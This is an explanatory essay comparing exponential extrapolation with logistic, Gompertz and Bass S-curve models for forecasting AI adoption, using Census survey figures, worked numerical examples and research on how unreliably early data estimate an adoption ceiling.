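# Exponential Extrapolation and S-Curve Diffusion Models as Forecasts of AI Adoption

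## Two ways to forecast how fast AI spreads

Forecasts of AI adoption estimate how many people and firms will use artificial intelligence, how heavily, and how soon. Two methods are common. Exponential extrapolation assumes that the recent percentage growth rate will continue, so something that grew by 50% in the past year is forecast to grow by 50% in the next. The other method fits an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off at a ceiling. Forecasters usually base the curve's shape on how earlier technologies spread.

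Exponential extrapolation and S-curve models can fit the same data and still give very different long-term forecasts. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share that had was 17.3% in the survey ending on November 16, 2025, and 24.6% in the one ending on October 4, 2026, the last before the bureau reworded its question, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is growth of about 49% a year. If that growth continues, 37% of firms will use AI in October 2027 and all of them will by spring 2030. The projection for October 2030 is above 120%, which is impossible. A symmetric S-curve through the same two points, with its ceiling at 100%, gives 35% for October 2027 and 71% for October 2030. The two forecasts therefore differ by two percentage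 points after one year and by about 50 after four. An S-curve that levels off at 40% also passes through both points, and it gives 39% for October 2030.

Economists call the spread of a technology through a population its diffusion. They pay particular attention to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which the whole economy uses. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), lists three marks of such a technology: it diffuses widely, it prompts further inventions, and its core keeps improving. According to the paper, AI appears to have all three. Continued improvement complicates forecasting because the product changes while it spreads. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, is different in 2026 from what it was in 2023, and many AI adopters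 do not use it at all. The Census Bureau's AI question, reproduced in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), long gave voice recognition as an example of AI.

### Three things called adoption

The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, between 0 and 100%. Estimates depend on who measures it and how. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the rate for the winter of 2025–26 at 18% if every firm counts equally (a firm-weighted rate) and at 32% if each firm counts by its number of employees (an employment-weighted rate). The second rate is higher because large firms adopt more often and employ most of the workforce. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18% with two other figures from late 2025. He reports that 41% of the workforce used generative AI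 at work and that 78% worked at a firm that had adopted some form of AI. These figures are consistent because a person can work for a firm that has adopted AI without using it.

Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses the technology, measured in hours, money or tokens. Providers count and bill AI use in tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long. By this measure, AI use in early 2026 was much more modest. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged an hour and a half a week. According to Allen, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, and only 12% did so daily.

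Adoption also includes how far an organisation has rebuilt its work around the technology, which is harder to count. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten of the executives they surveyed saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years, though the same executives expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, call adoption in American firms "already widespread but shallow". One explanation is that a firm has to spend on training, data and new procedures before it benefits from the tool. Rinehart (2026) argued in testimony to the US Senate that gains on single tasks do not automatically turn into measurable productivity, and that these complementary investments "matter enormously". Philip Lane (2026) of the European Central Bank, drawing on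 work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in *AI and the euro area economy*, describes the same delay as a J-curve, in which investment in a new general-purpose technology at first lowers measured productivity and the gains follow after a long lag.

A firm can therefore score high on one measure and low on another. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the examples of a company that pays for a subscription its staff rarely open, and a team that runs AI in production while most of its company has changed nothing. Forecasters skip two steps when they go from a projected adoption rate to conclusions about jobs or growth, and so do sceptics who take flat productivity as proof that few people use AI.

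### Shares have a limit and volumes have none that anyone can name

An adoption rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow by a constant percentage forever, and the higher the rate already is, the sooner that growth must end. The ceiling may be below 100%, since some firms may never find a use for AI. An S-curve has a ceiling built in, which makes it the natural choice for forecasting how many people or firms will use a technology at all.

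Spending, computing power and token use can keep growing after every firm has adopted AI, because existing adopters can use more. For example, revenue at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025, according to figures from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in early 2026 by The Decoder, an AI news site. An exponential curve fits those three years very well. Extended forward, the same trend gives $100 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and by 2030 Anthropic's revenue would exceed the output of the whole world economy. Chips, electricity and customers' budgets therefore limit these quantities too, but nobody can know those limits in advance, whereas the share of firms using AI cannot exceed 100%.

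Total use is the number of adopters multiplied by their average intensity of use, and the two can change at different rates. Adoption could level off at 60% of firms while token volumes double every year because the same firms give AI longer and longer tasks. Adoption could also grow while average intensity stays low, if millions of new users each ask one question a week. Allen points out that token volume in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI, which the adoption rate alone would not show.

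The choice of measure only partly determines which model to use. A share far below its ceiling grows almost exponentially for a while, as the Census example shows, and a volume may follow an S-curve whose ceiling is not yet apparent. Neither method has much data to use for reorganised work, because there is no agreed unit for counting it.

### What each method implies about speed and gaps

Exponential extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. For the Census share, it is about 21 months. Each doubling adds as many adopters as there were before it, so a technology can look marginal for years and then suddenly seem widespread. The main evidence for the method is its record within AI. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, repeating a saying of her colleagues, "The exponential continues until it doesn't." She recalled that people at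 the company believed every year that the pace could not hold, and each year it did. She also granted that the assumption could fail. Even if the models keep improving, she said, companies may be slow to deploy them for "human reasons" such as procurement, change management and uncertainty about what to use them for. Exponential extrapolation cannot predict when such a slowdown would begin.

An S-curve forecast assumes that adoption will eventually slow. The usual reasoning is that early users persuade others, which speeds up adoption until so few non-users remain that it slows again. The logistic and Bass models express versions of this idea as formulas. With a ceiling of 100%, the symmetric curve through the two Census points reaches its inflection point, where adoption rises fastest, around the end of 2028. Adoption is then growing by 12 to 13 percentage points a year, and growth slows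 after that.

An S-curve forecast needs a speed and a ceiling, and AI's short record makes both hard to estimate. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a paper on the diffusion of innovations through networks, finds only a handful of quantitative diffusion models built for AI. Forecasters who borrow values from older technologies may get the pace badly wrong even if the shape is right. For example, the paper cites work by Phillips, who found AI spreading through one American university 2.34 times as fast as the classical benchmarks. The paper itself studies booms that turn to busts, which neither common method can forecast because constant growth and standard S-curves never turn downward.

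The two methods also give different forecasts of the gap between large and small firms. Willison's averages of the Census surveys up to October 2026 put adoption at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 21.1% among firms with five to nine. If both groups move at the pace of American firms as a whole, constant growth takes them to 90% and 47% by October 2028, widening the gap from 20 points to 43. S-curves with a ceiling of 100% take them to 65% and 42% by the same date, a gap of 23 points, which is close to its widest. The gap narrows to 17 points by October 2030 and keeps closing as the large firms approach the ceiling.

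Adoption gaps eventually close only if all groups share the same ceiling. If small firms level off at 50% and large ones at 95%, the gap is permanent, and the curve alone can't show which assumption is right. If two countries' token use grows at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same but the absolute gap widens, and small differences in growth rates compound. Lane worries that if European firms adopt AI more slowly and unevenly than American ones, the existing productivity gap between Europe and the United States could widen.

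### Who relies on the forecasts

AI companies and their investors have the most money at stake, because they must commit to data centres one to two years before they know the demand. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports Amodei's reasoning. Tenfold annual growth would in theory justify buying about $1 trillion of computing capacity a year, but if revenue then came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. Fivefold annual growth from the 2025 level would bring in only about $250 billion in 2027. Amodei therefore buys less capacity than tenfold growth would justify and accepts that Anthropic may be unable to serve all its customers.

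The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank puts the debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centres, at more than $4 trillion, and warns that lower expectations of AI revenue could put those commitments under strain. Ordinary savers are also exposed. The companies in a JP Morgan index of those most affected by AI made up 44% of the S&P 500 in October 2025, up from 26% in late 2022, according to *All chips in!*, a Bank of England staff blog post.

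Central banks need to estimate how fast AI will spread because AI can raise both what an economy produces and what people spend. *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026) argues that the effect on inflation depends on anticipation. If households and firms quickly realize that their incomes will be permanently higher, they spend early and inflation rises before the new output arrives. If they learn slowly, most of that early pressure disappears. A central bank that overestimates the pace of diffusion will count on capacity that does not yet exist and set interest rates too low, while one that underestimates it may mistake healthy growth for overheating and keep rates too high. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, therefore wants early indicators from data and from businesses (*The AI Moment?*, Daly, 2026).

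Governments build the same guess into their budgets. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that the spread of generative AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, making output about 1% higher by 2036. Its former director, Douglas Elmendorf, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost, but doubted that "anybody can know". If the assumed boost is too large, tax revenue falls short and debt grows faster than planned. If it is too small, a government may cut spending unnecessarily and will probably be late to help workers whose jobs change.

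AI safety planners in governments and AI companies care less about the adoption rate than about what organisations let the systems do. A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot runs much less risk than one whose AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, move money or run equipment. The Bank of England notes that recent incidents have shown how hard such agents are to control, and that dependence on common technologies and providers ties financial firms more closely together, so a single fault can reach many of them. Planners who overestimate diffusion write rules for uses that never appear and lose credibility for the next warning, while those who underestimate it find agents at work in payments or hospitals before anyone has set up monitoring. If a regulator began writing a rule in October 2026 and took three years to finish, 82% of American firms would be using AI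 by then if growth stayed constant, and 60% if the S-curve with a 100% ceiling held.

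## The exponential, logistic, Gompertz and Bass models

Each of these four models gives the speed of adoption at any moment, which determines the curve over time. For the three S-curves, F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and it runs from 0 to 1. If 60% of firms will ever use AI (the ceiling) and 30% use it today, F is 0.5. The speed at which F rises per year is written dF/dt.

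### Exponential growth

The exponential model has one parameter, the growth rate g:

dA/dt = gA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(gt)

A is the growing quantity, A₀ is its starting value, t is the time in years and e is the constant 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. Because g is a continuously compounded rate, it is somewhat lower than the yearly percentage growth. The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI doubles in about 21 months, so g is 0.40.

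Persuasion produces this curve if every adopter brings in the same number of new adopters each year, however many people have already adopted. Growth in some input can also produce it without any persuasion. For example, token use doubles every year as long as the price of a token halves every year and customers respond by buying twice as many.

How the growth ends depends on its cause. Adopters who recruit others eventually run out of people to recruit, so persuasion cannot sustain exponential growth in the share of people who have adopted. Growth that comes from a falling price or an expanding supply of chips ends when the price stops falling or the supply stops expanding, which can happen at any level of adoption.

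### The logistic model

The logistic model keeps the persuasion and adds the shrinking pool of people left to persuade:

dF/dt = qF(1 − F), which gives F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−q(t − t*)))

Suppose each adopter influences others at a rate q. Early on, nearly everyone an adopter talks to could still adopt, but when half have adopted, half of those conversations are with people who already have. The percentage growth rate is therefore q(1 − F), which starts close to q and falls to q/2 when half have adopted and q/10 when 90% have. At the inflection point, t*, adoption is at half the ceiling and rising by q/4 a year. The curve is symmetric, so the climb from 10% to 50% takes as long as the climb from 50% to 90%. The model needs a few initial adopters, because nobody adopts without someone to imitate.

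Far below the ceiling, 1 − F is close to 1, so the logistic rule is almost the same as the exponential one. With q = 0.5 a year and a start at 1% of the ceiling, the exponential curve reaches 10% after 4.6 years and the logistic curve after 4.8, a difference of about ten weeks that few surveys could detect. The exponential reaches 50% after 7.8 years and the logistic after 9.2, and they reach 90% after 9.0 and 13.6 years.

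Rooftop solar panels in Catalonia followed this pattern closely. Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, used a register of installations that runs to May 2024, by which time 102,858 homes had panels. Home installations grew roughly exponentially from 2016 to 2022, then slowed in 2023. A logistic curve fits the whole period well, with q at 1.46 a year, an inflection point in late January 2023 and a ceiling of 118,600 homes. Extrapolating the exponential growth would have given accurate forecasts for years, then badly wrong ones within about eighteen months.

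Log-odds make a logistic curve easier to recognise. The odds of adoption are F/(1 − F), adopters divided by those who have yet to adopt. Under the logistic model the odds grow exponentially without end even though the share cannot, so their logarithm rises in a straight line:

ln(F/(1 − F)) = q(t − t*)

The slope of the line is q, and the line crosses zero at the inflection point. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of the Census share were −1.56 in November 2025 and −1.12 in October 2026, a slope of 0.50 a year, which puts the inflection point at the end of 2028. With a ceiling of 40%, the slope is 0.84 and the inflection point was around March 2026, so it has already passed. A line always fits two points perfectly, so neither calculation is evidence for its ceiling. Even a longer series often cannot identify the ceiling early in adoption.

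### The Gompertz model

Benjamin Gompertz published his formula in 1825 to describe human mortality. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, list it among the classical S-curves alongside the logistic and Bass models. As a model of diffusion it reads:

dF/dt = bF ln(1/F), which gives F(t) = e^(−e^(−b(t − t*)))

In the Gompertz model, the percentage growth rate, b ln(1/F), shrinks by a constant percentage every year. This happens if adopters persuade others but each adopter's influence fades as the novelty wears off. Because this rate falls from the start, the Gompertz curve, unlike the logistic, has no early stretch that an exponential describes well.

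The speed F ln(1/F) is greatest where ln(1/F) = 1, at F = 1/e, or about 37% of the ceiling. Nearly two thirds of adopters arrive after this inflection point, so the curve has a long, slow upper part. A Gompertz curve through the two Census points, with a ceiling of 100%, has its inflection point in early 2028 and reaches 60% in October 2030. A logistic curve with the same points and ceiling gives 71% for that month. The difference in timing grows at higher adoption levels, with the logistic reaching 90% in spring 2033 and the Gompertz at the end of 2036. Choosing between them means deciding whether the last third of firms will adopt about as readily as the first third did, and the early data provide little evidence on that.

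### The Bass model and a worked example

Frank Bass, a professor at Purdue University, added people who adopt without waiting for anyone else. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed what is now the standard forecasting model in marketing:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last factor is again the pool of people who have not adopted. In any year a fraction p of them adopts independently, because of advertising or their own judgement. A further fraction qF adopts by imitation, and this grows with the number of adopters. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic model. If q is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, so there is no S-curve. Because p gets the process going, the curve can start from zero:

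F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Forecasters who lack data of their own often use average values of p and q from earlier products. The best-known averages come from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) reports them as 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q.

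With those values, 3.6% of eventual adopters adopt in the first year, compared with 3% if nobody imitated anyone. Imitation brings in more people than independent choice once F passes p/q, about 8%, just before the end of the second year. The speed of adoption, (p + qF)(1 − F), peaks at F = (q − p)/(2q), or 46% of the ceiling. This peak comes after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41, or 6.2 years, when adoption is rising by 11% of the ceiling a year. Over the whole process, about a fifth of adopters decide independently and the rest imitate.

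Doubling either parameter brings the peak forward by about two years, but the curves differ in shape.

| | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p doubled to 0.06 | q doubled to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ceiling after 1 year | 3.6% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Share of ceiling after 5 years | 33% | 52% | 66% |
| Years until adoption rises fastest | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of ceiling at that point | 46% | 42% | 48% |
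| Fastest yearly gain, as share of ceiling | 11% | 13% | 21% |
| Years until 90% of ceiling | 11.8 | 9.6 | 6.9 |

Doubling p roughly doubles adoption in the first year but makes little difference to the top speed. Doubling q barely changes first-year adoption but nearly doubles the top speed and brings the 90% mark forward by almost five years. A forecaster who sees only the first year or two therefore learns mostly about p, while the later course depends mostly on q. Doubling both leaves the shape unchanged and halves all the times in the first column.

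The averages vary a good deal between collections of products. Bass's own eleven products have a mean p of 0.0167 and a mean q of 0.33, which put peak sales at 8.6 years. Kohli and colleagues studied 32 household products and found means of 0.0076 and 0.28, which put the peak at 12.7 years. Their products in fact took 19.6 years on average to reach peak sales. A curve drawn from average parameters is not the average of the products' curves, and one reason for the discrepancy here is that two fast sellers, the electric knife and the trash compactor, account for more than half of the total from which the average p is calculated.

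Forecasts of AI adoption depend heavily on which averages are used. If diffusion among American firms began with ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and every firm will eventually adopt AI, the averages of Sultan and colleagues give an adoption rate of 22% for early October 2026. Bass's averages give 12%, and those of Kohli and colleagues give 5%. The Census figure was 24.6%. The near match with 22% only weakly supports Sultan and colleagues' averages, because a ceiling of 50% would halve the forecast to 11%. For a long time, the Census question also counted voice recognition, which firms were using well before ChatGPT.

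The starting date is also a judgement. Modellers following Bass usually start from the year when sales reach 1% to 3% of their peak or of the cumulative total. Kohli and colleagues measured the time from a product's last patent before launch to its first substantial sales, and found an average of 8.3 years. Products with a longer wait also tended to have a lower p and to take longer to peak. An AI forecast that starts in 2022 leaves out the years when firms already had machine learning but used it little.

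### Bass's test and his colour television forecast

Bass tested his model on eleven consumer durables, meaning household goods that people buy rarely and keep for years. The test turns the equation into a prediction of yearly sales. If M is the number of eventual buyers and Y the number who have bought so far, sales in a year are

pM + (q − p)Y − (q/M)Y²

This is a parabola in Y. Sales rise as imitation builds up, then fall as buyers run out. Bass regressed each year's sales on cumulative sales and their square, and calculated p, q and M from the three resulting coefficients. According to his paper, the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well in historical data.

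That tests how well the model describes past data more than how well it forecasts, because most of the historical series already included the peak. Kohli and colleagues judge the model excellent at "backcasting", fitting a curve after the event, but unreliable on its own for forecasts early in a product's life. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, a study of twelve innovations, also found that estimated ceilings rise as later observations are added.

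Bass also made a long-range forecast for colour television sets. A trend line fitted to a few years of booming sales keeps rising, whereas a Bass curve with q above p has a peak and a decline, whose timing is estimated from the early figures. Colour sets went on sale in 1954, and Kohli and colleagues date the peak to 14 years later, in 1968. From sales up to 1970, they estimate p at 0.00011 and q at 0.64. These values imply that only about one in 9,000 of the remaining buyers would have bought a colour set independently in any year, so adoption was almost purely logistic. The formula for the peak gives 13.5 years, close to the actual 14, but the estimates come from data that include the peak.

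Forecasters have also used the Bass model before a product had any sales. *DIRECTV*, a paper on planning the launch of a satellite television service, describes a 1992 forecast that combined a survey of purchase intentions with guesses based on similar earlier products. The paper judges that the forecast matched actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 quite well. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn warn in *The Bass Model* that such analogies introduce a bias. The published values of p and q describe products that succeeded, since little is known about the sales patterns of those that failed. A forecast based on these values therefore assumes that the product will succeed and predicts only how quickly.

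The basic model counts only first purchases and ignores prices, so it can't forecast token volumes. Bass and two colleagues later multiplied the right-hand side of the equation by a factor that rises when the price falls or advertising grows. The factor speeds up or slows down progress along the same curve without changing the ceiling. Callau-Boix and colleagues inferred this factor for Catalan solar panels from the installation record. It followed public concern, measured by Google searches for the price of electricity and for Spain's "solar tax", more closely than it followed regulations or economic conditions.

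### Why imitation is not the only explanation

An S-curve can also arise without imitation. *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, contrasts two explanations. In the epidemic model, which underlies the logistic and Bass equations, adoption is slow because people lack information about what the technology does and how to use it. In the probit model, firms differ in their goals and abilities and so want to adopt at different times. Each firm adopts when the price falls below the threshold at which the technology becomes worth buying for it. Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* traces a derivation of the S-curve from differences between firms to a 1969 paper by the economist Paul David.

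Suppose an AI tool is worth $1,000 a year per worker to the median firm, and benefits across firms follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of four. The tool costs $16,000 at launch, its price halves every year, and firms buy it once the price falls to what the tool is worth to them. About 2% of firms buy at launch. Adoption reaches about 16% after two years, when the price is $4,000, then 50% after four years, 84% after six and 98% after eight. Adoption is fastest in the middle because most firms' thresholds lie near the median. The curve would be the same if the price stayed fixed and the tool's usefulness doubled every year.

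If the logarithms of the benefits follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic curve. A perfect logistic fit therefore does not prove imitation, and the q that a forecaster estimates may instead measure how fast prices are falling. The two explanations lead to different forecasts when conditions change. If the price in the example stuck at $1,000, adoption would stop at 50% if falling prices were driving it, but under the epidemic model adopters would go on converting others. Advertising and demonstrations help if information is scarce, but do little if firms already know about the technology and find that it costs more than it is worth to them.

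Several of these mechanisms affect the shape of the curve in distinctive ways. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2016) works out what each one implies when people differ from one another in any way. The simplest is inertia, in which people hear of an innovation at once but delay adopting it. The number of new adopters then falls from the first day, whatever the mix of quick and slow people, so an S-curve rules out inertia as the sole cause.

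Young calls the epidemic mechanism contagion. The test for it uses the speed of adoption divided by F(1 − F), where F is here the share of the whole population that has adopted. This ratio is also the slope of the log-odds line. Young proves that under contagion the ratio can only fall over time, however much people differ in how readily they respond to adopters or to outside sources. Adoption also cannot speed up after half the population has adopted. If the log-odds of AI adoption began to rise more steeply, contagion at constant rates could not fully explain it, and falling prices or better models would be plausible causes.

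Young also considers people who adopt once enough others have. These social thresholds concern the number of adopters, whereas the probit model's thresholds concern price, and they can produce very different ceilings from similar beginnings. In both of Young's examples, about 16% of people adopt without waiting for anyone. In the first, the thresholds average 50% of the population and vary widely. The early 16% persuade enough others to bring adoption to 25%, those bring it to 31%, and the steps keep shrinking until adoption stalls at 50%. In the second, the thresholds average 10% and lie close together, so adoption goes from 16% to 72% and then to nearly everyone. The first population's ceiling comes from the distribution of its thresholds, not from how useful the product is. The remaining half would adopt only after more than half of the population had, and about 16% of the population would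 hold out even if everyone else had adopted.

In the last of Young's mechanisms, social learning, people wait until earlier adopters' results convince them that the innovation is worth adopting. They weigh all the evidence since the launch, so adoption slows once the optimists have adopted and speeds up only as results accumulate. A new tool whose growth weakens after a strong start may therefore be following a social-learning curve that will later steepen. In that case, a symmetric S-curve fitted during the slowdown would set the ceiling far too low.

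These tests need good data. Young draws a contagion curve and a curve that contagion cannot produce, and the two look nearly the same. Only the ratio tells them apart, and survey noise can easily hide it. Young does not consider shape tests a substitute for detailed records of who adopted and when. Callau-Boix and colleagues ran several of these tests on Catalan solar panels and found no clear evidence of anything beyond contagion. They also fitted a Bass model, which gave a p of zero and so did no better than the plain logistic. But they add that many influences can make the adoption rate rise roughly in line with the number of adopters, and the Bass equation will then fit with "effective" values of p and q that do not measure independence and imitation. Similarly, Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, find that the usual curve is consistent with either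 social learning or differing thresholds, even when they add the pattern of spread across a map. Weighing the two explanations takes other information.

For AI, some of that other information is available. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly themselves, so not knowing that the technology exists can hardly be holding their firms back. The epidemic account may still apply to knowledge of how to use it. Falling prices and improving models fit the threshold account better. Both mechanisms are probably at work, but an adoption curve alone is not enough to determine their proportions.

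### Successive generations

All the models so far treat the technology as one unchanging product. John Norton and Frank Bass published an extension in 1987 for products that come in generations, such as memory chips. Each generation has a Bass curve of its own, and buyers of the old one gradually move to the new:

users of the old generation = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

users of the new generation = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

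Here m₁ is the number of eventual users of the old generation if nothing replaced it, and m₂ is the number of additional users whom only the new one attracts. F₁ and F₂ are Bass curves, each starting at its own generation's launch. The new generation draws its users from m₂ and from everyone who has already adopted the old one.

Suppose that of 100 firms, 50 would eventually use an early AI product, and that a better one launched four years later appeals to 30 more. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 for both, 25 firms use the old product after eight years and 15 use the new one. Use of the old product peaks soon afterwards, and by year 14 only 9 firms still use it, while 63 use the new one. Someone who tracked only the old product would see saturation and decline while the number of firms using AI was still climbing towards 80. Someone who fitted a single S-curve before the new product appeared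 would put the ceiling at 50.

The model explains past successions well. Forecasting with it requires the launch date and added market of products that do not exist yet. It also assumes that users switch completely, but many firms run an old and a new AI model side by side.

*Toward a new AI winter?* models a moving ceiling without specifying generations in advance. Each of several linked technologies follows a logistic curve, and a technology's ceiling rises when related technologies are more developed than it is. In simulations with ten technologies, each linked to five others, a technology can level off and later start growing again because those linked to it have advanced. The paper compares this with computer processors, whose clock speeds and power use flattened while the number of transistors kept rising as makers put more cores on each chip.

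A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. If a new generation arrived every two years with twice the ceiling of the last, total use would double every two years, with some unevenness, even though each generation levelled off. The share of firms using AI can grow this way only until the ceiling nears 100%, but token volumes or spending can show steady exponential growth even if every generation of models saturates. Extrapolating that growth means forecasting that new generations will keep arriving on time and enlarging the market by the same proportion.

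## Why early data cannot show where growth will stop

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate starts at q and falls as adoption approaches the ceiling, so the only early sign of a ceiling is a slight slowdown. Suppose 5% of firms use a technology today and q is 0.5 a year. If the ceiling is 50%, a tenth of eventual adopters have adopted, and growth has slowed to 90% of its starting rate, or 0.45 a year. If the ceiling is 100%, a twentieth have adopted, and growth has slowed to 95% of its starting rate, or 0.475 a year.

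Survey error hides a difference this small. Both curves pass through 5% today, and a year ago they stood at 3.16% and 3.09%. A random sample of 10,000 firms has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points at that level, roughly five times the gap. In practice the gap is even smaller, because the forecaster has to estimate q from the same data. If q is raised to 0.53 on the curve with the 50% ceiling, both curves grow at the same pace today and differ by less than 0.05 points at all earlier times.

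Projected forward, these two matched curves stay close at first, reaching 7.9% and 8.0% after one year and 17.6% and 19.1% after three. They then diverge, reaching 30% and 39% after five years and 48% and 89% after ten.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because a small error in the growth rate can change the estimate greatly. When the percentage growth rate is plotted against adoption, a logistic curve becomes a straight line that starts at q and reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, data up to 5% adoption cover only the first twentieth of the line, and the forecaster has to extend it over the rest. With q fixed at 0.5, the growth rate at 5% adoption should be 0.475. An estimate of 0.45 would put the ceiling at 50%, and an estimate of 0.49 would put it at 250%, which is impossible for a share.

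Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the errors in estimating a logistic curve's ceiling from early data. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 artificial series, each a logistic curve with a known ceiling and random noise, then cut them off at various stages and fitted a logistic curve to what remained. With data up to 5% of the ceiling, a straight-line fit to the log-odds gave a median estimate of 0.4 times the true ceiling, and half of all estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times. Nonlinear least squares, the more usual method, picks the curve with the smallest squared distances from the data. Its median estimate was 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

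Conditions in this test were favourable, since each series had 50 yearly observations and the true curve was logistic. Estimates of the growth rate were about right at every stage, but estimates of the ceiling were too low until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Typical forecasts from the log-odds fit followed the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then levelled off too soon. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

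The Census Bureau's figure for American firms was 24.6% in October 2026. This falls short of that 30% to 40% stage if the ceiling is 100% and is well past it if the ceiling is 40%. A forecaster therefore has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data are sufficient to estimate it.

### Estimates that move as data arrive

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, showed that the same problem affects the Bass model. They found that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation. They also fitted the model to twelve innovations by nonlinear least squares, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by 10% and p rose by 15%. If those ratios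 held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by more than 40% and q would fall by more than half.

The drift in the estimates could have come from changes in the markets instead of poor estimation. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore ran the same test on simulated data that followed the Bass equation, and the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could come out 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. The errors were larger when the data were noisier, the series was shorter or adoption was further from the ceiling.

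These errors are hard to notice because they offset one another. For a product whose true p is 0.03 and true q is 0.38, errors of exactly that size put the forecast sales peak at 5.8 years instead of 6.2, and its height at 10.9% of the true ceiling instead of 11.1%. A company checking its sales against this forecast would find little wrong at the peak. But by year 15, the forecast has levelled off at 79% of the true ceiling, while actual adoption has reached 97%.

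Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that population growth, prices and differences among buyers can also make estimates drift. But when they added parameters to allow for such influences in six of the innovations, the drift grew. Forecasters also cannot apply a standard correction to every ceiling. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a follow-up study, reports that the estimates move in opposite directions depending on how lopsided the underlying curve is, which early data do not show either.

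### How much data, and how simple a model

Researchers have known since the 1980s that early data do not determine a diffusion curve. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) credits the point to Heeler and Hustad in 1980 and to Srinivasan and Mason in 1986. Heeler and Hustad advised having at least ten years of annual figures. Sales of a typical household product peak after about six years, according to averages from Sultan and colleagues, so ten years of data include the peak and part of the decline. Generative AI will have ten years of data at the end of 2032, counting from the release of ChatGPT.

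Wagenvoort found that the error in the estimated ceiling depends mainly on how much of the curve the data cover, while more observations mainly improve the estimate of the growth rate. The Census Bureau's fortnightly surveys therefore measure the current pace of AI adoption well but provide little information about its ceiling. Meade likewise warns in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications* that forecasts made before the inflection point are highly uncertain.

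Meade counts 29 diffusion models in the literature and notes that none is best for every case, and that the model that fits past data most closely may not forecast best. He and Towhidul Islam proposed scoring models on both their fit and the stability of their one-step-ahead forecasts, then combining the forecasts of the models that score well.

Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, reviewed the research and concluded that simpler diffusion models tend to forecast better than more complex ones, and that a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is a difficult benchmark to beat. Both conclusions fit what Van den Bulte and Lilien saw when they added parameters, because each extra parameter lets the curve fit more of the noise. Simplicity helps only up to a point, though, since Meade and Islam (2006), in *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*,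 a review of 25 years of work, would expect a diffusion model to be more accurate than a general-purpose method that extends a straight-line trend.

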